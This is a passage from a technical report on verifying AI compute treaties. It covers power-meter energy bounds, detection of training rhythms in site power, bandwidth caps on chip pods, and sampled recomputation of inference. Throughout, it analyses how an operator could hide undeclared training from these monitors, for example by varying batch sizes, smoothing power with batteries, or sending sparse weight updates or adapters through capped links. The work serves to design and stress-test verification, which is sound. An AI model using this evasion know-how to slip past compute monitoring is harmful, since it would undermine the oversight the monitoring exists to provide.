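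This calculation covers one second on an A100, with energy in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second in the declared 16-bit format, and the declared work uses 42% of that, or 131 trillion.

| | Honest work at its most expensive | Cheap declared work plus hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| Declared operations | 131 trillion × 2.19 pJ = 287 J | 131 trillion × 1.10 pJ = 144 J |
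| Overhead | 101 J | 60 J |
| Hidden operations | none | 361 trillion × 0.51 pJ = 184 J |
| Total on the meter | 388 J | 388 J |

The hidden work is 361/312, or 1.16, times the most the chip could have done in the declared format. The bound can exceed 1 because the hidden operations use an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast. The chip has time for about 362 trillion of them in the remaining 58% of the second, which matches the energy limit. This is the worst case that Kimpson and colleagues report, and it already assumes that the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work and that this work really ran, neither of which a power meter can confirm.

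### What it takes to tighten the bound

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound, because there may be no real schedule that reaches every favourable extreme at once. To find out how much an operator could actually hide, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same declared operations and nearly the same total energy. One run did only the declared work, in an energy-intensive form, while the other did that work with less energy and used the difference for hidden operations. The meter's test accepted hidden work of up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

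These hidden operations use only 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy used to multiply by zero, which computes nothing useful. When a layer of a real language model ran in the 8-bit format, each added operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. At that rate, the energy hidden in the experiment would have powered useful work equal to about 0.09 of the chip's capacity.

The bound falls quickly if the verifier knows more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

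| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, to within 0.05 picojoules per operation, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in the measured model layers | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and loaded with data throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

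The second row also requires the verifier to know the operator's clock speed, which is hard to measure. Rerunning the work shows how much energy it uses at the verifier's clock speed, but the operator may have used a different one. If the verifier can't measure the operator's clock, the bound stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might one day pick up the clock's frequency. The error of 0.05 picojoules is also an assumption. Four A100s of the same type agreed to within 2–3%, but the differences could be larger with other chips, firmware and cooling. An error of 0.2 picojoules would raise the bound from 0.34 to about 0.54.

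The assumption about real model layers seems the most reasonable, because an operator that trains a model has to multiply real numbers. It also requires no access to the site. Applying only this assumption to the first row would lower the bound from 1.16 to about 0.40 by the same formula. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves room for a lot of training.

Even 0.059 would allow a lot of hidden computation at a large site. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their result to many chips, but if it scaled in proportion to the number of chips, 10,000 A100s could perform about 1.8 × 10^17 hidden operations a second. They would reach the draft treaty's post-training ceiling of 10^23 operations in 6.3 days at that rate, and in less than eight hours at 1.16.

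For a site that mostly decodes, the right figure is unknown. The declared work in these measurements was all large matrix multiplications limited by arithmetic, whereas the energy per operation in decode depends heavily on how many requests the chip handles together. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, serving 256 requests at a time instead of one cut the energy per generated token by a factor of 17 to 72, though each token takes about the same number of operations. A verifier that didn't know the number of simultaneous requests would have to allow for a far wider range than the twofold one in the A100 example. Trustworthy request logs could narrow the range, but rerunning the work would help more.

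Each watt that the verifier can't explain could power about 0.4 trillion hidden operations a second, or 0.13% of an A100's peak, at the energy per operation estimated for model layers. An uncertainty of 50 watts per chip could therefore hide computation equal to about 6% of peak. The trainer chips in the reinforcement learning runs described earlier reached 8–10% of their peak, so a modest uncertainty across many serving chips could hide a good deal of training. This estimate probably overstates how much the operator could hide, because training also uses energy to move a lot of data and while it waits.

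The bound also covers only work that the operator didn't declare. In a reinforcement learning run, the operator can truthfully declare the rollouts as inference, and their energy then counts as explained. The operator needs to hide only the passes and updates on the trainer chips. These make up between a tenth and five sixths of the run's operations, by the estimates in the section on how a run uses chips.

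### The rhythm of synchronized training

Total energy doesn't show how power changes over time, and in ordinary large-scale training power follows a regular cycle. All the chips run their forward and backward passes together and draw high power. Then they exchange gradients, and their power drops while they wait for data. In large runs the cycle often repeats about once a second. Because the chips' power rises and falls at the same time, the swings add up at the site's supply. If every chip in a cluster of 100,000 H100s fell from full power to idle at the same moment, the site's demand would drop by 66.7 megawatts, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). Real swings are smaller, but grid operators already worry about them.

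Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this signal using a model of training power that Ko and Zhu built for studies of grid stability. Power cycles 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, staying high for 55–80% of each cycle and then dropping by about 30%. At each simulated site, one large job accounts for 90% of the peak AI load, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs make up the rest. The detector has to determine whether the large job is training or inference.

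A regular cycle concentrates its power fluctuations at one frequency, which appears as a narrow line in a spectrum. A simple search for this line works only if the cycle's period stays constant. In practice the period drifts, because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, and overheating or a congested network can slow the cluster for seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a signal as its frequency drifts.

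The tracker divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz (cycles per second) and compares each with the median of that frame. It then looks for the best path from frame to frame:

score = (total contrast along the path − λ × total frequency steps) / number of frames

Contrast is the natural logarithm of a frequency's strength relative to the median. The penalty λ is 1, so moving to a neighbouring frequency subtracts one unit of contrast. Training produces a drifting line that the path can follow. The simulated inference also has peaks, but they jump between frequencies, so the penalty for following them exceeds the contrast gained.

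Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that about 1% of inference recordings would exceed it. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected at least 96% of training recordings, even with very strong drift. A search for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a perfectly steady cycle, but only 23% of runs whose cycle drifted by around 0.4 Hz.

An ordinary meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that filters out faster changes before taking readings needs about 3.4 readings a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. That rate is enough for Rahman and Tajdari's chip-counter detector, which uses many features, but too slow to capture this cycle.

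### The cost of hiding the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight classes of disguise at 46 settings in total, assuming that the operator knew the detector and its threshold. The tracker detected at least 95% of recordings at 43 of the 46 settings. Random pauses hid at most 24% of recordings, and the setting that hid that many made training take about 2.6 times as long.

Varying the amount of work in each training step was the only disguise that worked well. It doesn't slow the chips, but the model learns less from each token because some steps use far more data than is efficient. The table gives the results for two versions of this disguise, including the extra computation that a small model of 30 million parameters needed to reach the same quality.

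| | Version with the greater cost | Strongest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute recordings hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs detected within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs detected within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs detected within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra computation | 267% | 93% |

An operator would have no reason to choose the version with the higher overhead, since it also hides less. The relevant overhead is therefore 93%, or 81% with training settings tuned separately for each method. Nobody has measured this overhead on a large model.

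The daily figures come from a test that accumulates evidence over successive five-minute recordings. Testing each recording separately with a 1% error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site, whereas the combined test produced three in 2,000 simulated days of honest work. The combined test missed 13% of runs after a day, and it would have missed nearly all of these however long the verifier waited, because their recordings looked too much like inference. An operator that knew which cycle speeds produced such recordings could aim for those speeds.

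This is a strong result for an ordinary pretraining run. A run of several weeks would either stand out within hours or need nearly twice the computation to have a modest chance of staying hidden. But the result rests on simulated data, and the simulated inference has weaker support than the simulated training. Ko and Zhu took their training parameters from published measurements but offered no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own and did not check it against recordings.

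### Honest rhythms and smoothed power

The most doubtful assumption in that inference model is that serving has no regular cycle. *LLM-PowerTrace* reports such a cycle in power measured under a steady load. When a server keeps a fixed number of requests of similar length in progress, they tend to start and finish together, so power repeats with a period close to the time one request takes. If answers are short, this cycle could fall inside the tracker's range. Variable requests from real customers would blur it, but a company that runs a large batch of similar tasks might produce a clear line.

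Kimpson and colleagues confirmed that such loads cause false alarms. They tested three classifiers on five loads that trained no model, including inference with regularly timed requests and a chip's own power controller switching back and forth. Every classifier labelled at least 97% of recordings of each load as training. A faster meter would not help distinguish training from a load whose power draw follows the same pattern. An alarm therefore means that something at the site draws power in a training-like rhythm, and inspectors would have to find out what it is.

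Permitted training causes a similar difficulty. In the simulation, the tracker can also find fine-tuning runs, which have a slower cycle of 0.3 to 0.7 Hz and a deeper drop in power. If an agreement allows small fine-tuning jobs, the verifier must estimate the size of the job that produced a given line. Kimpson and colleagues note that this requires the energy measurement from their other paper, which gives only a weak limit.

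Some forbidden training could also cycle too slowly for the tracker to detect. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* cites measured power swings that repeat from once a second to once every few tens of seconds, but the slowest cycle in the tracker's search range takes 3.3 seconds. A verifier can extend the range to slower cycles by using longer frames. An operator that deliberately slows its cycle has to use more data per step, which eventually wastes computation.

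Batteries or other storage could remove the training rhythm from the metered power without changing the training run. The storage would charge when the chips draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot, so a meter upstream would record nearly constant power. Companies also have legitimate reasons to install it. *EasyRider* (2026) describes hardware that smooths the power of training racks to meet grid operators' limits. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) simulates a site with a 20-megawatt swing at 0.5 Hz and finds that storage removes much of the swing. The verifier could put its meter between the storage and the chips, or meter the storage itself, which would have to charge and discharge at the rhythm of the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier needs many more meters and closer access.

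### Whether reinforcement learning would show it

Neither paper models reinforcement learning, whose cycle of rollouts and updates is much slower than the one the tracker looks for. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports rollout stages of 492 to 586 seconds for a search task and training stages of 301 to 449 seconds for mathematics. One of the shortest published cycles comes from *ScaleRLT* (2026), which used eight chips and answers of at most 512 tokens. The table compares some of these times with the tracker's range.

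| Cycle | Time per cycle | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the simulation | 0.7–2 seconds | 0.5–1.5 Hz |
| Range the tracker searches | 0.6–3.3 seconds | 0.3–1.7 Hz |
| *ScaleRLT* | about 70 seconds | 0.014 Hz |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 8 billion parameters | 462 seconds | 0.002 Hz |
| Yao and He | 1,344 seconds | 0.0007 Hz |

The chips could still produce a faster rhythm while they process rollouts for an update, because they run many forward and backward passes in a row. The rhythm's speed depends on the length of the texts. The long rounds of passes that Yao and He reported would also be too slow for the tracker. Shorter texts could bring the rhythm into the tracker's range, but it would last only as long as the update, and the tracker needs a line that persists through most of a five-minute recording. In *ScaleRLT*, training takes about 30 seconds, or 43% of the cycle, and is followed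 by 40 seconds of other work.

The disguise that carried a 93% penalty in pretraining might also arise naturally in reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues found that the work and time per update varied even when they left the chips' settings alone, because the model's answers varied in length. It is unknown whether this variation is large enough to disrupt the tracker. Only extreme variation did so in the simulation, and many systems group texts to even out the work.

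In a split system, the trainer chips may also draw too small a share of the site's power. Morrison and colleagues report that the trainers used 12% of the total energy in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run. In the simulation, the large training run accounted for 90% of the peak load. The strength of a line grows with the square of the power swing, so a fall from 90% to 12% would make it more than 50 times weaker. The trainers were idle three quarters of the time, so their share was higher when they worked. If they then drew the H100's full 700 watts, they would have accounted for about a third of the power, and the line would still be about eight times weaker than in the simulation.

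This is an estimate, and the simulations do not settle it. The tracker detected every run whose share was only 20%, but the rest of the load in that test was other training and fine-tuning, whereas in a reinforcement learning run it is mostly decode. The tracker's threshold also allows for small training jobs at 5% of the peak load and fine-tuning jobs at another 5%, so a group of trainers with a 12% share is not much larger than this permitted background.

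Kimpson and colleagues included one load that they call asynchronous training, and their three classifiers detected it in 47%, 59% and 100% of recordings. The name is misleading here because the load was an ordinary training cycle with irregular timing and no other work at the site. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, most chips generate text continuously and never join the training cycle. The paper also lists runs that abandon synchronized steps among the cases its method does not cover.

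A run that is mostly decode, with occasional updates on a few chips, would therefore probably not show the assumed cycle at the site's meter. This is inferred from timings and average power, since the published power data on reinforcement learning are not detailed enough to test it. Morrison and colleagues measured power several times a second but report averages for each stage, and Sharma and colleagues report averages for each phase of the work. *LLM-PowerTrace* has detailed recordings of 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs, but none of reinforcement learning.

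### Slower signals that a meter might detect

Reinforcement learning could have a different power signature, on a scale of minutes. When the same chips generate rollouts and train, many run out of work near the end of each rollout stage. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that the last few long answers took 30–80% of the rollout time and left the 16 chips with at most half an answer each, on average. In *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout stage. Site power should fall as the chips finish and jump when training begins. The difference in power between generating and training matters less, since the generating chips that Morrison and colleagues measured drew almost as much power as chips in pretraining, which averaged 620–649 watts.

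In a split system, weight synchronization might be the clearest event, and it briefly stopped Yao and He's generators in every cycle. If most chips at a site paused together, even a slow meter would record the drop in power, and a service for customers would have little reason to pause that regularly. But some of the systems described earlier hardly pause, and a site that updated its generators at different times would spread the drop over time.

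A verifier would need to record power for hours to find either pattern, since ten of Yao and He's cycles take 3.7 hours. It would also need to rule out innocent causes. A company that tests a model on one large set of problems after another would produce a similar sag in power at the end of each set, because its chips also wait for the longest answers. Nobody appears to have measured how often honest sites do this.

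A first test could use existing equipment. Sharma and colleagues' software read every chip's energy counter five times a second during reinforcement learning on up to 80 H100s, which is fast enough for the tracker. The sum of those readings would leave out the energy used by cooling, networking and the servers' other processors, but it would show whether a real run has the one-second cycle, a slower one, or neither.

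## Tests of network limits and network traffic

A verifier can restrict a network link as well as measure it. Several proposals would divide a data centre into small groups of chips and cap the data that each group exchanges with the outside. The cap would leave enough bandwidth to serve customers but too little for ordinary large-scale training. One small test supports this for conventional training, but it did not include reinforcement learning. The available figures suggest that a cap would slow some reinforcement learning runs a hundredfold and others hardly at all.

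### Why training needs a faster network than serving

A large training run uses many copies of a model, each on its own group of chips. Each copy processes different text, and the copies then average their gradients over the network so that they all make the same update. Each weight has its own gradient, so each step moves about as much data as the model contains. Copies that serve customers don't need to exchange data with each other. They only receive prompts and send answers, at a few bytes per token.

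*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 TB in a 16-bit format, and each copy of the model has to send and receive that much at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, that is about 270 GB a second in both directions combined. A rack of 72 chips that serves the same model at 10,000 tokens a second per chip needs about 1.4 MB a second, at two bytes per token, so the training traffic is nearly 200,000 times as large.

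The basic design is a pod, a group of chips with fast links inside and a slow link to everything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes pods with a fixed membership, and a looser version that caps the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart proposed building pods from existing chips with special network equipment, which inspectors and cameras could check without seeing any code. They suggested about 128 chips per pod, which is enough for efficient inference. The outside link would run at perhaps 1 megabit a second, while links inside a data centre often exceed 400,000 megabits a second. They wanted training across pods to take about 100 times as long as it would with fast links.

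Such a tight cap also delays an honest operator that needs to load a model. At 1 Mb/s, the 810 GB of Meta's Llama 3 405B would take 75 days to transfer. Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that opens the fast link briefly, for example once every 48 hours.

### A prototype on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a working version in a project supervised by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by an ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server counted the bytes sent and received and reported the totals every 15 seconds.

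The tests included two training jobs, on language models with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters, and three kinds of inference. Another test used DiLoCo, a low-communication training method in which each server trains its own copy of the model for many steps (500 in this test) before the servers average their changes.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s, averaged over five minutes |
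| DiLoCo | None for long periods, then peaks of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Text generation | About 0.01 MB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |
| Short video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with longer gaps than for images |

On this evidence, they proposed a limit of 1 MB/s and an alert when the total passes 2 GB in an hour. The hourly total matters because short bursts can fall between the 15-second readings. Both training jobs and DiLoCo exceeded the limits by a wide margin. Inference stayed below 1 MB/s, except when the servers loaded a model. The margin for image generation was small, though. If its peaks continued for an hour, they would add up to 2.5 GB and set off the hourly alert.

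Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but they report only traffic, not running times under a cap. Their totals allow a rough estimate of the slowdown. The ordinary run moved more than 10 TB, which would take about 83 minutes to send at 2 GB/s and 116 days at 1 MB/s, or 2,000 times as long. DiLoCo moved about 100 GB, which would take 28 hours at 1 MB/s. This is about 20 times the ordinary run's 83 minutes, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted. The ordinary run also used a method that sends weights as well as gradients between servers, so it needed more bandwidth than some other forms of training.

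The test shows that the traffic gap exists on real hardware and remains after a basic attempt to close it. It provides little evidence about security, because the monitor was software on the operator's own servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to fool. They did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, and warn that the limit may not work against either. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cautions more generally that progress in distributed training may quickly make such limits less effective.

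### The objection from reinforcement learning

Joshua Clymer makes the case against network limits in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* Most of a reinforcement learning run is inference, which a network cap has to allow. Clymer imagines an operator that generates rollouts on the 95% of its chips that the verifier monitors and computes the updates on the 5% it has hidden. The 5% is a guess, but it is plausible given Clymer's report that past intelligence estimates of hidden military assets, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of 15%.

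The proposed split is plausible for a run that discards many of its rollouts. By the formula in the section on how a run uses chips, trainers need only 5% of the chip time if they train on about one in seven generated tokens. With the utilizations from Yao and He's run, they could train on almost two in five with the same 5%. Tasks with long prompts would need more trainer chips.

The operator still has to send new weights to the generators. Clymer assumes a cap of 100 KB/s for a rack of about 100 chips, which Clymer estimates is five times what Google's text traffic would require. At that rate, a 3 GB model would take about eight hours to arrive, whereas developers normally update generators every few minutes. Clymer expects this delay to be acceptable because rollouts are getting longer and a model can learn from somewhat outdated ones.

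These numbers seem less favourable to the operator than Clymer suggests. The *Qwen-CUA* run made 1,000 updates in five days. If each update took eight hours to reach the generators, the same run would last almost a year. Even if the generators received only every fourth version, the largest lag that run allowed, it would take nearly three months. The 3 GB figure also assumes that the operator can split a 100 GB model into 32 independent parts, and nobody has shown that this works for frontier reinforcement learning. The objection is stronger if the operator can send much less than a full set of weights, as published methods already do.

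Clymer proposes three stronger measures, and thinks that any one of them would make training with current algorithms impractical:

- The verifier accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory, so that little is left for secret rollouts.
- The verifier erases the chips' memory every few minutes, before new weights can finish arriving.
- The verifier reruns a sample of the outputs precisely enough that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry undeclared data.

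Clymer guessed that developing algorithms to get around these measures would take at least a year, unless AI speeds up the research. Clymer at first doubted that governments could introduce the measures at short notice, but later judged this feasible and expected prototypes within months.

A reader suggested checking that each chip's memory holds the registered weights, which would take up space that training needs. The reader also suggested comparing any other weights with known models, which would expose a generator running updated weights. Clymer agreed that these checks were valid, but had focused on methods that don't require trusting existing hardware.

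### Sending new weights through a capped link

How much a cap slows reinforcement learning depends mainly on the size of an update. If the generators can keep working while new weights arrive, then

slowdown = the larger of 1 and S / (B × T)

where S is the size of the update, B is the cap, and T is the usual time between updates. The example below uses the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier, with 140 GB of weights and a 0.4 GB LoRA adapter.

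An update that contains only the changed weights falls between these two sizes. Miahi and Belilovsky found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) that about 99% of weights stay exactly the same from one update to the next in the 16-bit format that generators use. This format is coarse, so a weight changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of its value, or about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. A typical reinforcement learning update is about 0.000003, so it is lost in rounding. The trainer keeps these small changes in its 32-bit copy, where they add up until the 16-bit value changes.

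Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the changed values, which cut each transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to about 108 MB, a factor of 130. The generators still received exactly the right weights. They trained this model over the public internet, and its test scores rose steadily. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also reports that more than 99% of weights often stay the same, and calculates a hundredfold reduction in the data sent. If the factor of 130 holds for a 70-billion-parameter model, each update would be about 1.1 GB.

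The table includes a third cap of 1 gigabit a second (1 Gb/s, or 125 MB/s), which the company Lucid Computing proposes in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* for a rack of 72 chips.

| What the trainer sends | At 1 Mb/s | At 1 MB/s | At 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 140 GB | 13 days | 39 hours | 19 minutes |
| Changed weights only, 1.1 GB | 2.4 hours | 18 minutes | 9 seconds |
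| LoRA adapter, 0.4 GB | 53 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 seconds |

The runs described earlier updated their weights every 4.4 to 22 minutes. At 1 MB/s, sending all the weights would make a run 100 to 530 times slower, about the slowdown Scher and Thiergart wanted. Sending only the changes would make it four times slower at the shorter interval and no slower at the longer one. Sending a LoRA adapter would make it at most 1.5 times slower.

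The cap of 1 Mb/s is much more effective. It would slow a LoRA run by 2.4 to 12 times and a run that sends changed weights by 6 to 33 times. An operator could reduce the slowdown by updating the generators' weights less often, at some risk to learning. Chen and colleagues accepted rollouts up to 16 updates old. Miahi and Belilovsky found less tolerance for delay in a related test, in which four trainers worked separately between exchanges and the generators received new weights only at each exchange. The longest stable gap they found between exchanges was eight steps for one family of models and four for another.

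These times assume that only the receiving pod has a cap. If the trainers are also in a capped pod, their outgoing link must carry the update too, but a relay outside the pods can copy it for all the generators. Miahi and Belilovsky used such a relay.

Traffic to the trainers can matter as well. The text of the rollouts fits easily through a 1 MB/s link, but the 37 GB of mixture-of-experts records that Yao and He's trainers received with each batch would take 10 hours. A tight cap would force an operator to do without these records and risk unstable training.

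Erasing memory affects the three kinds of update differently. After each erasure, the generator has only the approved model, so the operator has to send every change since the start of the run. Earlier work that Miahi and Belilovsky cite found that reinforcement learning changes 5–30% of a model's weights in total. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is at least 7 to 42 GB, which takes 2 to 12 hours to send at 1 MB/s. An adapter is 0.4 GB however long the run has lasted, and takes about seven minutes. Erasing memory every few minutes would therefore stop most runs that send changed weights. A LoRA run could still use its generators part of the time if the erasures came more than seven minutes apart.

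### Training that stays inside a pod

No cap on a pod's outside link affects training done entirely within the pod. Scher and Thiergart's 128 chips would be enough for a serious run. If they are H100s, they have about 10 TB of memory in total, and full training of the 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.26 TB, not counting working memory. At the speed the draft treaty assumes, they would reach the treaty's post-training ceiling of 10^23 operations in nine days. At a tenth of that speed, which is closer to what published reinforcement learning runs achieve, they would need about three months.

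Smaller pods would lengthen this but would also make serving large models less efficient. Some hardware also makes small pods difficult. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a group of Google's AI chips can include more than 9,000 processors on one internal network. A verifier that watched only the links between such groups could miss an entire frontier training run.

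A cap is therefore most useful against training that needs many pods at once. It also slows reinforcement learning if the trainers and generators are in different pods and exchange full sets of weights. It does not affect rollouts and has little effect on a LoRA run whose updates fit through the link.

### Weight synchronization as a signal

Even if new weights fit under the cap, a monitor on the link might detect them. They would arrive at every generator at similar intervals and in similar amounts, a pattern that customers' prompts would rarely follow. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, the transfers stayed near 108 MB throughout training.

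The monitor needs to count incoming and outgoing data separately because they can differ greatly. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 H100s would send out about 96 MB/s while serving customers, mostly because a common message format wraps every token in about 250 bytes of labels. The incoming text would come to only about 1.8 MB/s, assuming four bytes per token and Cankaya's input rate.

| Added incoming traffic for the 70-billion-parameter model | Update every 4.4 minutes | Update every 22 minutes |
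|---|---|---|
| All weights | 530 MB/s | 104 MB/s |
| Changed weights only | 4 MB/s | 0.8 MB/s |
| LoRA adapter | 1.5 MB/s | 0.3 MB/s |

Each copy of the model on the generators needs a transfer of this size, unless the copies share one. A full synchronization would be obvious against 1.8 MB/s of prompts. Sending a LoRA adapter every 4.4 minutes would nearly double the incoming data, which a verifier should also notice if the site normally handles only text. At the longer interval, the increase is about a sixth, and ordinary changes in demand could easily hide it. Adapters sent at the short interval would total 5.5 GB an hour, which exceeds the prototype's hourly limit of 2 GB, but at the long interval they would total only 1.1 GB.

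Some permitted traffic looks similar to weight synchronization. Loading a model sends the same weights in the same direction as a full synchronization, so only the frequency differs. A site that runs only permitted inference might still load models often if it moves chips between services as demand changes. A company that offers customized models may also send LoRA adapters to its chips throughout the day.

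Images and video are harder to distinguish from small updates. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack that mainly analyses images could receive 30–60 MB/s, so a 0.4 GB adapter would equal only 7 to 13 seconds of normal traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested generating images and video from short captions, which creates outgoing traffic. They did not test a service that receives video, where a tight cap and a search for unusual input would both work less well.

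The verifier could remove part of this ambiguity by controlling how weights enter a pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the operator first send the weights to a server that the verifier trusts. The server would check that they belong to a permitted model and forward them over a fast link. Any large transfer by another route would then be suspicious. But honest operators would also have to register their customers' adapters, and small updates could still arrive among the prompts.

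Monitors elsewhere in the network would detect other kinds of transfer. Cankaya estimates that monitoring a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and monitoring the network that connects chips to storage would cost 0.3–0.5%. A monitor on the storage network could record when chips load models and when trainers save their progress. It could also detect updates that pass through shared files, as one of RadixArk's methods requires. However, chips in the newest racks communicate over copper cables. A verifier can tap optical fibre by splitting off some of the light, but Cankaya expects a copper tap to need the manufacturers' help and at least a year of preparation. If trainers and generators share such a rack, their synchronization traffic may never reach a monitor.

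Nobody appears to have measured how reliably a monitor can recognise weight synchronization, or how often permitted traffic would trigger a false alarm. Cankaya's larger plan is to record a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the traffic for later checks, so a monitor would not have to guess the traffic's purpose from its size.

### Lucid Computing's plan for larger models

Lucid Computing's proposed design aims to prevent the training of new models larger than today's frontier, rather than to stop post-training. When the proposal was published, the company had not built the design or tested it against an adversary. Each pod would have only enough memory to serve the largest permitted model. Besides the 1 Gb/s cap, a router would send every request to a randomly chosen pod, so that pods could not easily pass intermediate results to one another. Tools such as web search would have to run outside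 the pods.

The company considers a new model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its guess for the current frontier. Training would require about 480 TB of memory, so the operator would have to divide the model among at least 16 racks and send intermediate results between them for every token. A simplified form of the estimate is

slowdown ≥ τ × 2(P − 1) × b / (f × B)

Here τ is the number of tokens a rack could process per second without limits (12,000), P is the number of parts (16), b is the data per token at each crossing (about 8,000 bytes after compression), f is the share of racks that can use a given message (1/16), and B is the cap (125 million bytes per second). The result is about 370, so a run that normally takes 69 million chip-hours would take 26 billion.

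This estimate comes from an analysis that Lucid Computing generated with an AI research tool. The company tried to choose assumptions that favour the operator, but the result depends heavily on the random routing. If the operator can decide which racks share a router, the slowdown could fall to a factor of about 25. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to assign racks to routers at random and reassign them regularly.

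The company says that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within one pod are outside its threat model, and leaves them to a later system that reruns samples of the work. The memory limit would still restrict them somewhat. At the company's figure of 8 bytes per parameter, full training of the permitted 6-trillion-parameter model needs 48 TB, more than one rack has. LoRA training, or full training of a much smaller model, could fit.

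The figure of 370 overstates the design's protection against reinforcement learning across pods. Random routing is inefficient for a message that only one pod in sixteen can use, but every generator can use the same new weights. At 1 Gb/s, a full set of weights for the 6-trillion-parameter model would take 13 hours to arrive. If the operator sent only the changes, and these were a hundredth of the total size, they would arrive in eight minutes, within the usual time between updates.

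## Recomputing declared inference instead of classifying it

With every method described so far, the verifier judges a workload by outward traces such as power, current or traffic volume. With recomputation, the operator declares which model produced which output, and the verifier checks this directly by rerunning a random sample and comparing the outputs. Like the signature check on electric current, this needs no examples of hidden training, because anything the declared model can't reproduce counts against the operator.

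### Committing to the traffic and sampling it

Cankaya and colleagues would place network taps on every link between a cluster and the outside world. A tap computes a hash of the passing data, which changes if any bit of the data changes and doesn't reveal the contents. The full check has five steps:

1. The tap sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier.
2. The operator stores the traffic itself, with a manifest that lists which data belong to which request.
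3. Some time later, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator enters those data into a sealed facility, which confirms that they still match the hashes.
5. The facility runs the declared model on the recorded prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer.

The verifier already holds the hashes when it chooses its sample, so the operator can't rewrite the record afterwards. In the version described in *If you can't trust then verify*, the operator also relays every outgoing message and can recompute the hash, to make sure the verifier's device isn't leaking secrets.

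Cankaya and colleagues specify only how to capture traffic and safely transfer hashes. Their device would also remove places where an operator could hide messages, such as free fields in packet headers and small variations in timing. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

The sample can be small. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, then

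chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Total traffic doesn't appear in the formula. A sample of 3,200 records has a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. If the operator misreports only 0.01%, the same sample has a 27% chance, and the verifier needs about 32,000 records to reach 96%.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

A chip keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. On an AI chip, the order depends on the hardware, the software version and how many requests the chip handles together. The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then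 differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with random choice switched off, produced 80 different answers.

The paper's own method keeps such differences from accumulating. The verifier feeds the recorded answer back into the model and computes, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next. Because the whole text already exists, the verifier can do this as prefill, which often processes 3 to 5 times as many tokens a second as decode.

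Models normally choose tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed. If both sides use the same seed, the verifier can reproduce the choice. The score for one token is

score = (ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_c + T × g_c)

where v is the token the verifier would have chosen and c is the one on record. For each token, ℓ is the model's own rating and g is the random number that the seed assigns to it. T is the temperature, a setting for how much chance matters. The score is zero when the tokens agree, which happened for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs, and it grows with the strength of the disagreement. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold from honest runs on trusted hardware.

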